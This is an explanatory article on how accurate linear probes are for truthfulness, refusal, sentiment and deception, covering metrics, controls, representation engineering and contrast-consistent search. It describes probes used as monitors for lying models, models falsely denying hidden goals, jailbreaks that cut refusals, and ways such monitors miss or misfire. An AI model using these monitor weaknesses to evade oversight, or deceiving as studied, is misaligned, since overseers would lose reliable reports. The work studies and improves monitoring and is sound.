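# How accurate linear probes are for truthfulness, refusal, sentiment and a model's own reasoning

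## What a linear probe is and what its score means

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a neural network's internal activations. The network stays frozen during this training. In language models, the property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or it may concern what a text means or what the model is doing, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words in older language software. AI safety researchers have since adopted probes as monitors that need little compute, and the accuracies quoted for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment often exceed 90%. These scores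 depend on which texts the researchers chose, how they labelled them, where in the network they took the activations and which metric they computed.

### Activations and the residual stream

Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and convert each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020), and the numbers at any intermediate point are the model's activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers work on one shared vector per token. Each layer takes that vector as input, computes something and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If hₗ stands for the stream after layer l, then

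hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention part and mₗ the output of its multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons. Attention mainly carries information from one token position to another, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, while the perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. A position can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The vector at the last word of a sentence can therefore reflect the whole sentence, and the vector at the first word cannot.

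The residual stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A single coordinate need not mean anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, the model would behave the same if one rotated the whole space along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. So a property that the model stores in a simple way will tend to lie along a direction, which is a particular combination of coordinates, and a linear probe can find that direction. A linear probe can miss properties that a model encodes along a curve or through interactions between features, and Barez and colleagues cite a fair number of known cases.

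### Training a probe

The first step in building a linear probe is to collect labelled texts. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used 306 true facts to build a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model. They put each fact into two conversations, using the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start) to tell the model that it was an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. In both, the user asked for a fact, and the assistant's reply gave the true fact without its last five words, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. They labelled the honest version 0 and the deceptive version 1. A dataset like this, whose two classes come from telling the model to behave in two opposite ways, is an instructed contrast.

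The second step is to run every text through the model and record the activation at one layer and one position. The position matters a good deal. In their example pair of conversations, Bajwa and Poesio take activations only from the 7 tokens, out of 56, in the truncated fact. The system prompt contains the word "deceptive", and a probe with access to that position could score perfectly by detecting the word. When several tokens are eligible, researchers take the last one, average over all of them, or let the probe learn how much weight to give each.

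Next comes the fitting. The probe's score for an activation h is

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

with one weight per coordinate and a constant b. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and picks the weights that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the training examples, where y is the label. The bracketed part punishes confident mistakes heavily. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the probe from latching on to quirks of the training set. A score above 0 means p is above one half, so 0 is the usual dividing line.

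The difference of class means is simpler still. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

A new activation's score is its projection onto w. The method needs no optimisation, and with matched pairs the subtraction cancels whatever the two members share. But it ignores how coordinates vary together, so a coordinate that varies widely for irrelevant reasons can outweigh a small but reliable one. Linear artificial tomography, Zou and colleagues' 2023 method, which produced many of the quoted accuracies, also scores text by projecting activations onto a direction.

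The last step is to test the probe on texts that were not used to fit it. This is essential because, when the vector has more coordinates than there are training examples, some weighted sum will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Both texts in a matched pair have to go in the same part of the data split, or the probe's score will partly reflect topics it was trained on. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset is called in-distribution accuracy. Transfer is performance on a dataset with different topics, forms or situations. Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on transfer because in-distribution scores cannot distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that detects something that merely accompanied deception in the training texts.

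### Accuracy, ranking and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when the classes differ in size. If 90 of 100 test reviews are favourable, a probe that calls every review favourable has 90% accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples, so the same probe scores 50%.

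Both measures need a threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting one half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it because no threshold carries over from logistic regression to the difference of means, or from familiar data to new data. Because AUROC doesn't use a threshold, a high AUROC on new data does not show that anyone could have set a workable one in advance.

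AUROC and accuracy are on different scales, though authors often set them side by side as if they were on the same one. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 82% at the best threshold, and a balanced accuracy of 90% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965.

Anyone who runs a probe as a monitor will care more about its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless texts trigger an alarm, and then count how many of the bad ones do. On the same bell-curve assumption, the probe with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of positives at that setting. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report both kinds of figure for a probe that separates true from false denials of a hidden goal: an AUROC of 99.5%, and a detection rate of 94% at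 3% false positives. (Theirs is a small transformer with far more capacity than a linear probe.)

Even a good detection rate can produce mostly false alarms if the thing to detect is rare. Take a model that lies in 1 message out of 1,000, and a probe that catches 60% of lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. Ten thousand messages then contain 10 lies and 9,990 honest messages:

| | Lies | Honest messages |
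|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 | about 200 |
| No alarm | 4 | about 9,790 |

About 3% of the alarms are real. The probe would still do well on standard measures. Its AUROC would be about 0.95 if its scores followed bell curves, and 97% of its alarms would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest messages. Its accuracy on the 10,000 messages is 98%, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would get 99.9%. For half of its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%. Most published probe scores come from balanced or nearly balanced test sets, so on their own they are little help in estimating how many alarms would be real when lies are rare.

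A further adjustment helps when two scores have different chance levels. If a is the accuracy and c the accuracy that guessing would reach, the chance-corrected score is

(a − c)/(1 − c)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. An accuracy of 70% comes to 0.40 when there are two equally common classes and to 0.60 when there are four. The 90% on the lopsided reviews comes to 0, provided c is the score for always naming the commoner class. For AUROC, c is 0.5. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalises the idea: he replaces c with a floor, the score that some declared simple input already allows, and the 1 with a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. Noise in the labels is one reason why a ceiling may lie below 1.

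### Picking the best layer

A model can have dozens of layers, and researchers commonly try a probe on each one. If they then report the layer with the highest test score, that score overstates the probe's accuracy, because they picked the layer partly for its luck on the test examples. A probe with no real signal scores around 50% on 100 balanced test examples, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 29 such probes, if independent, will average about 60%, or about 53% with 1,000 test examples. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their probes are far from independent and the real inflation should be smaller.

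Choosing the layer with the best test accuracy inflates a probe's score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 layers per model, reports an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in networks trained on brain recordings. Scores there drop by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case, when the layer is chosen on separate validation data instead. For language models with decent test sets, the inflation is probably a percentage point or two. That is too little to make a 60% probe look like a 95% one, but it could easily change which of two close methods looks better.

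Reporting the layer that scores best on the test data can inflate a probe's score, and there are several ways to avoid or measure this. One is to fix the layer beforehand. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on errors in financial question answering, places the probe two-thirds of the way through the layers in all three models it covers, where it scores at most 0.013 AUROC below the best layer. Another is nested cross-validation, used in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), which chooses the layer anew within each training portion, without using the test portion. A third is a permutation test, which measures how often chance alone would produce so high a score. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) swaps the true and false labels at random within each pair, reruns the whole procedure including the scan over layers, and records the best score.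 None of 200 such reruns matched the real result, so the probability of getting it by chance is about 1 in 200 or less. Many papers still report the best test layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) says that it does this, and notes that the figure describes the strongest signal available rather than the score a selection procedure would have given.

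### Controls: what else could produce the score

A probe may have learned its task from the training labels without relying much on what the model's activations encode. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

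The linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A perceptron probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the perceptron could have got nearly all of its score by memorising. This is the main empirical argument for keeping probes linear. The control also changed the conclusion about where ELMo holds grammatical information. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

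*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. Belinkov adds that the design suits properties of words, and that it is unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences, such as truth and sentiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one adaptation. Its probes predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when the experimenters patch them into another run. Earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real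 probes score higher than this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

A cruder control is to compare the probe with random directions. The experimenter draws many arbitrary vectors, scores the test set with each and looks at the spread. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.94 at its best layer and easily passes a permutation test. But many of its scores at different layers fall within the range produced by 2,000 random directions, which also includes scores as far below chance as 0.22 and 0.18. This is probably because the two groups of texts differ in so many ways that almost any direction partly separates them, with a score either above or below chance. A permutation test can't detect this problem because it only tests whether the difference between the groups is an accident of sampling, not whether it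 is the difference the labels describe.

The same worry is a reason to compare the probe with a text baseline, a classifier that uses only the wording and not the model's activations. If false statements in a dataset contain more negations, or harmful requests contain more violent verbs, a program that counts words will score well. A similar score from a probe then shows only that the model represents the words. Garg re-examined well-known probe results and found that text alone largely accounts for some of them.

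### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe that passes all these checks shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of activations predicts it. It does not show whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment he did with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained models on data where a given property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

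Finding out about use takes an intervention. Amnesic probing removes the probe's direction from the activation,

h̃ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²) w

and lets the model carry on from the altered vector. If its performance on some task collapses, the information in that direction mattered for the task. If nothing happens the result is ambiguous, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Activation patching instead copies the component along w from a text that has the property into the run on a text that lacks it, and the experimenter checks whether the output shifts. In steering, one adds a multiple of w to the stream and watches the behaviour.

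The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering the model. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for steering when the concept was deception or high-stakes situations. The reverse was true for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The best layer for steering was also sometimes well before the best layer for detection.

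A probe can be useful as a monitor even if it detects only a by-product of the property it is meant to track, just as a smoke alarm detects a fire by its smoke. But such a probe can fail without warning if circumstances change and the by-product disappears, which is one reason transfer scores matter. A truth probe with 95% accuracy also does not by itself show that the model uses a representation of truth when it writes its answer.

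### First-order and meta-cognitive properties

The properties people probe for fall roughly into two groups. A first-order property belongs to the text or its subject, such as whether the statement "Bishkek is in Germany" is true or whether a film review is favourable. A meta-cognitive property belongs to the model's own knowledge or processing, such as whether it will answer a question correctly or whether it relied on a hint in the prompt. A rough test is to keep the text fixed and change the model. The statement about Bishkek is false whichever model processes it, but whether a question is answered correctly may depend on the model.

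The term "metacognition" comes from psychology, where it means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Psychologists distinguish type 1 sensitivity, which is how well someone does a task, from type 2 sensitivity, which is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreed definition for language models. Some researchers apply the word to any model that revises its own output, while others apply it only to judgements of competence that draw on internal representations.

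Whether a model will answer correctly depends partly on the question's difficulty, which is largely a property of the question rather than the model. A text classifier trained on one model's record of right and wrong answers can learn which topics the model tends to get wrong without access to its activations, so probes that predict correctness need a text baseline as much as other probes do. Predicting a model's errors with a probe also doesn't show that the model monitors itself, since the probe may be doing all the monitoring.

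Refusal passes the swap test for a property of the model, but researchers often label their data by whether the request is harmful, which is a property of the request. Labels for honesty (agreement between a statement and what the model holds true) can also depend on either the text or the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues split knowing falsehoods into contextual ones, where the transcript alone shows that the model is contradicting an established fact, and introspective ones, where the label requires knowledge about the particular model. For example, two of their test models give the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. A deception probe's score therefore means little unless one knows which kind of falsehood was in the test set.

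## What Zou and colleagues measured in 2023

The usual source for the 90% figure is *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, a paper on reading and altering the concepts that language models represent internally. They report an accuracy of "over 90%" for two probes, one that detects whether a prompt asked the model to be honest or dishonest and one that separates harmful instructions from benign ones. Neither figure measures how accurately a probe identifies true statements or predicts refusals. Their truthfulness scores for the LLaMA-2 models come from multiple-choice tests and are mostly well below 90%, and they report no accuracy for sentiment in text.

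### How linear artificial tomography finds a direction

Linear artificial tomography, or LAT, starts with a prompt template about the property being studied. For truthfulness, the template contains an instruction to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, a question with a candidate answer, and the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The researcher records the activation at the last token, where the model would predict the missing word.

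Accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues fed in descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events without the template. A high LAT score therefore shows that a model can work out the property when prompted to, but is weaker evidence that the model keeps track of it at other times.

The researcher then groups the activations into pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and scales the difference to length 1:

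d = (hᵢ − hⱼ)/‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most. If the differences average zero, this is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σ (v·d)²

Zou and colleagues call v the reading vector. They score a new text by computing v·h, as with any other linear probe. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough to find v.

The steps so far require no labels. By default the pairs are random, so in a balanced set about half of them contain two true answers or two false ones. With random pairs, PCA finds the intended property only if it varies more than anything else. Suppose truth shifts one coordinate by +a or −a, while an irrelevant feature, such as answer length, varies along another coordinate with variance σ². Before rescaling, the differences between random pairs have variance 2a² along the first coordinate and 2σ² along the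 second. PCA therefore picks out truth only if a² is greater than σ². Matched pairs are much safer. If the two members differ only in truth, the irrelevant feature cancels and the variance due to truth doubles to 4a².

Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because the researcher uses labels only at the end, to choose the layer and the sign. (PCA cannot distinguish v from −v, so the researcher needs labels to tell which direction means "true".) The term is fair for their truthfulness tests, but for harmfulness they used labels to form the pairs, and for honesty they built the labels into the prompts. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, also uses the name "LAT" for both unsupervised and supervised versions, with either PCA or an ordinary supervised probe as the last step.

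PCA has no obvious advantage if labels are available. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared LAT and other methods for detecting concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and the difference of class means was one of the strongest.

### Where "over 90%" appears

For the honesty probe, Zou and colleagues took true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell. They presented each statement as the model's reply to two instructions, which told it to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They computed the difference between the activations under the two instructions at every token of the reply, then reversed the sign of every second difference before applying PCA. Without the reversal, the differences would all point roughly the same way, and PCA would remove that shared direction when it subtracted the average. The resulting direction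 distinguished held-out honest examples from dishonest ones with over 90% accuracy.

This is an instructed contrast, like the one Bajwa and Poesio used for their deception probe. The two classes differ only in the instruction. Both contain the same true statements, so they do not differ in truth or in what the model asserts. Attention can carry information about the instruction's wording to every later token. Zou and colleagues describe the result as in-distribution generalisation. Later deception probes have reused the same kind of data.

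Zou and colleagues give a few examples as evidence about lies that no prompt asked for. In one, a model playing a student admits to copying a friend's homework. In another, it plays a killer who tells the police it was self-defence. The scores along the honesty direction are visibly different in the two cases. They also built a lie detector by adding up the scores from the middle 20 layers. It flagged lies, but also phrases that only discuss lying, such as "too high that it would raise suspicion". They left a comprehensive evaluation to future research, so there is no accuracy figure for detecting lies.

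*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* describes an independent rebuild of the detector on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The rebuilt detector separated requested lies from requested facts well, and it also responded to made-up answers about things that do not exist. But it also flagged fiction, correct Python code, and a correct subtraction of 3 from 10 "qubiots", though it responded much less strongly when the unit was dollars. When the model was asked "Do you like dogs?", the detector responded to the answer "No" but not to "Yes". The author suspects that it detects any departure from recalling facts. Such a probe could still pass the original test, because the replies in that test contain neither fiction nor code.

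The harmfulness probe used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Zou and colleagues took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a dataset for research on attacks, and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They paired each harmful instruction with a benign one, put them into the usual chat format without asking about harm, and again got over 90% on held-out instructions. The two collections also differ in style and subject, and Zou and colleagues give no text baseline, so it is unclear how much of the score the wording alone would have produced.

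In a more informative test, Zou and colleagues next added jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to get round a model's safety training. The probe's accuracy stayed above 90%, but the model's behaviour changed a great deal. On a separate set of 500 instructions, half of them harmful, Vicuna refused 99% of the harmful ones without a jailbreak, 65% with a manual jailbreak and only 16% with an automatically generated suffix. A perfect detector of harmful instructions would therefore have correctly predicted whether Vicuna refused in about 97% of cases without a jailbreak, but in only 57% with the suffix. The probe's stable accuracy under attack is good evidence that it tracks something about the request rather than whether the model will refuse.

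The direction can still influence refusal. Zou and colleagues pushed each activation further along it, toward whichever end the activation already leaned, so that apparently harmful requests looked more harmful and benign ones more benign. With the suffix present, refusals of harmful instructions rose from 16% to 83%, while compliance with benign ones fell from 98% to 92%.

### Truthfulness on multiple-choice tests

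TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its MC1 version, each question comes with several answers, only one of them true. LAT scores every answer and picks the one with the highest score. Zou and colleagues found the direction separately from three sets of examples: 50 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions; 5 written by a LLaMA-2 model; and the 6 sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer. They compared LAT with the standard evaluation, which picks the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability, and with a verbal rating, in which they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale.

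| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Verbal rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| LAT, ARC-Challenge examples | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| LAT, generated examples | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

The LAT scores range from 49.6% to 69.8%. Each is an average over 15 runs, with the layer chosen on validation examples. Choosing the layer with the best test score would have added about 3 points on average, and 10 in one case (from 54.2% to 64.2%). Most of that gap probably comes from poor choices on validation sets of only 5 to 25 examples, rather than from luck on TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

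Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often know the true answer and give another, which they call dishonesty. But scores on the standard evaluation depend on familiar wording as well as truth, so a low score need not mean that the model is misrepresenting what it knows. Consistent with this, asking the 70B model to rate the answers raises its score from 29.9% to 59.2% without a probe. For the 13B model, the rating does slightly better than LAT with the ARC-Challenge examples.

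LAT was also sensitive to suggestion. When the prompt included a user's random guess about how truthful the answer was, the 7B model's score fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, and the 70B model's from 64.3% to 58.1%. With the activation taken at the middle fragment of the word "truthfulness" instead of at the last token, the 7B model's score fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. The result can therefore depend heavily on the token position the researcher picks, even when the question and answer stay the same.

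Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples before answering, on five more conventional benchmarks. Both methods used the same number of examples. The scores below are averages over the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. The last column applies the chance correction and converts the result to the equivalent accuracy on a task with two equally common classes.

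| Benchmark | Options | Few-shot | LAT | LAT, two-class equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 48.4% | 59.2% | 73% |
| RACE | 4 | 49.5% | 60.3% | 74% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 59.9% | 65.7% | 77% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 67.9% | 68.7% | 80% |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 84.6% | 86.4% | 91% |

The 70B model's 62.5% on OpenbookQA, for example, is a chance-corrected score of 0.50, equivalent to 75% with two classes. This conversion is rough. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, 62.5% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81 and a balanced accuracy of about 73%. TruthfulQA questions vary in their number of options, but if guessing would get 20 to 25% of them right, the LAT scores on TruthfulQA correspond to about 67% to 80% with two classes.

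Accuracy for truthfulness reaches 90% only on ARC-Easy, where the raw score for the 70B model is 92.6%. The same model already answers 88.7% of these questions correctly with few-shot prompting. On harder questions, a low score may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge as much as any weakness in the probe, since a direction cannot mark the right answer if the model lacks the information to identify it.

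Zou and colleagues also warn that a small fraction of runs may score far below the mean, because the randomly sampled examples happen to vary in some superficial way that the first principal component picks up. This is the case where σ² exceeds a². The rebuild on Mistral-7B had a similar problem when its author added pairs of fiction and lies to the training data. Logistic regression still separated facts from lies, but PCA no longer found a direction that did, apparently because fiction and lies differ more in wording than facts and lies do.

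### No score for sentiment

In one appendix table, Zou and colleagues report results for six tests of plausibility, entailment and reading comprehension on DeBERTa, a model that reads text but does not generate it. LAT averages 82% across the six tests and scores highest, at 97%, on choosing the right ending to a story. Another table gives accuracies for utility (81.0%), morality (85.0%), power (72.5%), probability (92.6%) and risk (90.7%). They report no text-probing accuracy for a sentiment dataset.

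The utility probe comes closest to sentiment. Its prompt template is about the amount of happiness in a scenario, and the probe is used to pick the better of two scenarios. For example, forgetting a protective mask when visiting a pet shop counts as better than forgetting it when visiting a nursing home. Choosing between them requires judging the consequences, because the wording of the two sentences is almost equally gloomy.

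The figures for probability and risk are 92.6% and 90.7%, but these tests also involve picking which of two examples ranks higher, which is easier than classifying a single example against a fixed threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, and treating the two examples as unrelated, these figures correspond to balanced accuracies of about 85% and 83%.

For emotion, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios meant to provoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust. A two-dimensional plot of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's activations shows a cluster for each emotion. They call the reading vectors highly effective at classifying the scenarios, but give no accuracy. They report percentages for emotion only on pictures of a cartoon character, which they ran through CLIP, a model that links images and text. Accuracy on 128 test images ranged from 60.9% for disgust to 74.2%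 for happiness, at the best of 12 layers. The paper uses a sentiment classifier only to grade text written by a steered model.

### The best reader of utility barely steered the model

Zou and colleagues compared five ways to find a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They first measured how accurately each direction classified scenarios. Then they cut scenarios off halfway, let the model continue them while adding or subtracting the direction, and checked whether the text became more positive or negative. Finally, they removed the direction from the activations and measured how much accuracy fell. Logistic regression classified best, but steering with its weights changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The difference between class means did best across the three tests overall.

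*On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, which criticizes the paper's reception, takes the classification result as a sign that an ordinary linear classifier reads activations as well as the new method. It adds that one experiment is not much evidence about which methods work well.

A related study, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, reports a similar result for the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat. Logistic regression reached about 83% accuracy. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that reached about 78% without training data. Random directions reached around 60% in later layers, after the experimenters oriented each one towards higher utility. Logistic regression was again a poor choice for steering in later layers. When the experimenters deleted its direction from the activations, a newly trained classifier could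 recover utility about as well as before, whereas deleting the difference of class means removed much of the information.

The experimenters think that logistic regression had picked up spurious correlations, cues that go with utility in this dataset but have no effect on what the model writes. There is also a more innocent possibility. If the activations of the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix C, the best weights for separating them are

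w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts weight away from noisy directions and towards coordinates that help cancel the noise. The resulting probe can detect the classes very well while pointing in a direction far from the actual difference between them, even when the data contain no spurious cue.

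## Truth of factual statements

To study truthfulness, researchers usually give a language model statements they have written or collected, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and train a probe to classify them as true or false. The model doesn't make these claims itself, so the probes reveal little about its honesty. Linear probes score well above 90% on short, simple facts. On other benchmarks their accuracy ranges from about 62% to 98%, and a change of wording can reduce a near-perfect probe's accuracy to below chance.

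### Scores on familiar data

Azaria and Mitchell, who compiled the statements in Zou and colleagues' honesty test, published one of the first truthfulness probes in 2023. Their often quoted accuracy of 71% to 83% comes from a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, using activations from OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, so their results measure transfer to a new topic. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset to train a linear probe on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.96.

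Scores are lower on TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions on which Zou and colleagues' direction identified the true answer 50% to 70% of the time. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) split the benchmark into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, whose layers each contain several heads working in parallel. The best probe, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. That figure is for one head's contribution to the residual stream, not the whole stream. Always answering "false" would get about 56%, because the benchmark has more false answers than true ones. Because there were nearly 1,200 validation pairs, choosing the best of about a thousand heads can inflate the score by only a few percentage points.

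Two later studies got similar results. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 82.3% on TruthfulQA from combining several attention heads of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports 80.0% to 82.5% from the residual streams of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A supervised linear probe therefore seems to achieve about 80% to 83% on this benchmark with models of that size.

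Aiersilan also covers FEVER, HaluEval and a synthetic set of simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. FEVER consists of claims with labels based on Wikipedia, and HaluEval supplies a passage of evidence with each question. Each dataset has only 400 items, 80 of them for testing, so an accuracy of 80% on one test set has a margin of error of about ±9 points. Each score comes from the best layer, but using one fixed layer per model would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.02.

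Linear probes are less accurate on some datasets when trained on older models. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J with three datasets: BoolQ (yes–no questions from web searches), CREAK (claims written by crowdworkers) and SciQ (science exam questions). The table includes the GPT-J scores.

| Data | Source | Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
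| BoolQ | Liu, Casper and colleagues | GPT-J | 62.5% | – |
| CREAK | Liu, Casper and colleagues | GPT-J | 71.0% | – |
| SciQ | Liu, Casper and colleagues | GPT-J | 88.6% | – |
| TruthfulQA | Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, one head | 83.3% | – |
| TruthfulQA | Liu, Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, several heads | 82.3% | – |
| TruthfulQA | Aiersilan | three 7–8B models | 80.0–82.5% | 0.904–0.915 |
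| FEVER | Aiersilan | three 7–8B models | 82.1–90.0% | 0.921–0.960 |
| HaluEval | Aiersilan | three 7–8B models | 96.7–97.9% | 0.997–0.998 |
| Synthetic facts | Aiersilan | three 7–8B models | 91.3–96.3% | 0.998–1.000 |

The passage of evidence probably accounts for much of the HaluEval scores. Aiersilan found that the spread of the model's attention in the first layer already separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. A single layer is unlikely to be enough to recall facts, but it may be enough to match an answer against a passage. On the synthetic facts, the probes rank nearly every true statement above every false one, but misclassify 4% to 9% of the statements because the fixed threshold is in the wrong place.

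### Contrast-consistent search

All the probes in the table need labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none for training, contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Take the question "Are cats mammals?", an example from *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). The researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", records the model's activation for each, and looks for a linear probe that assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The loss for each pair, in the notation of *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is

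[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second term pushes one of them towards 0, since the probe could otherwise minimize the first term by assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Swapping the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives 0.01, so the loss, like PCA, does not determine the sign of the direction. It also does not rule out a probe that only detects the word "Yes", which would assign 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text and have zero loss. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts before training. This removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*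 points out that the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the loss used in contrast-consistent search does not single out knowledge. For example, a probe could mark "Yes" as true for every question of more than six words and "No" as true for every shorter one. Its probabilities would be 1 and 0 for long questions and 0 and 1 for short ones, so its loss would be zero even though its answers depended only on question length. A linear probe can do this only if the activations encode that combination of length and answer along a direction. In controlled experiments, contrast-consistent search found features other than knowledge and performed about as well as unsupervised methods that do not use negation.

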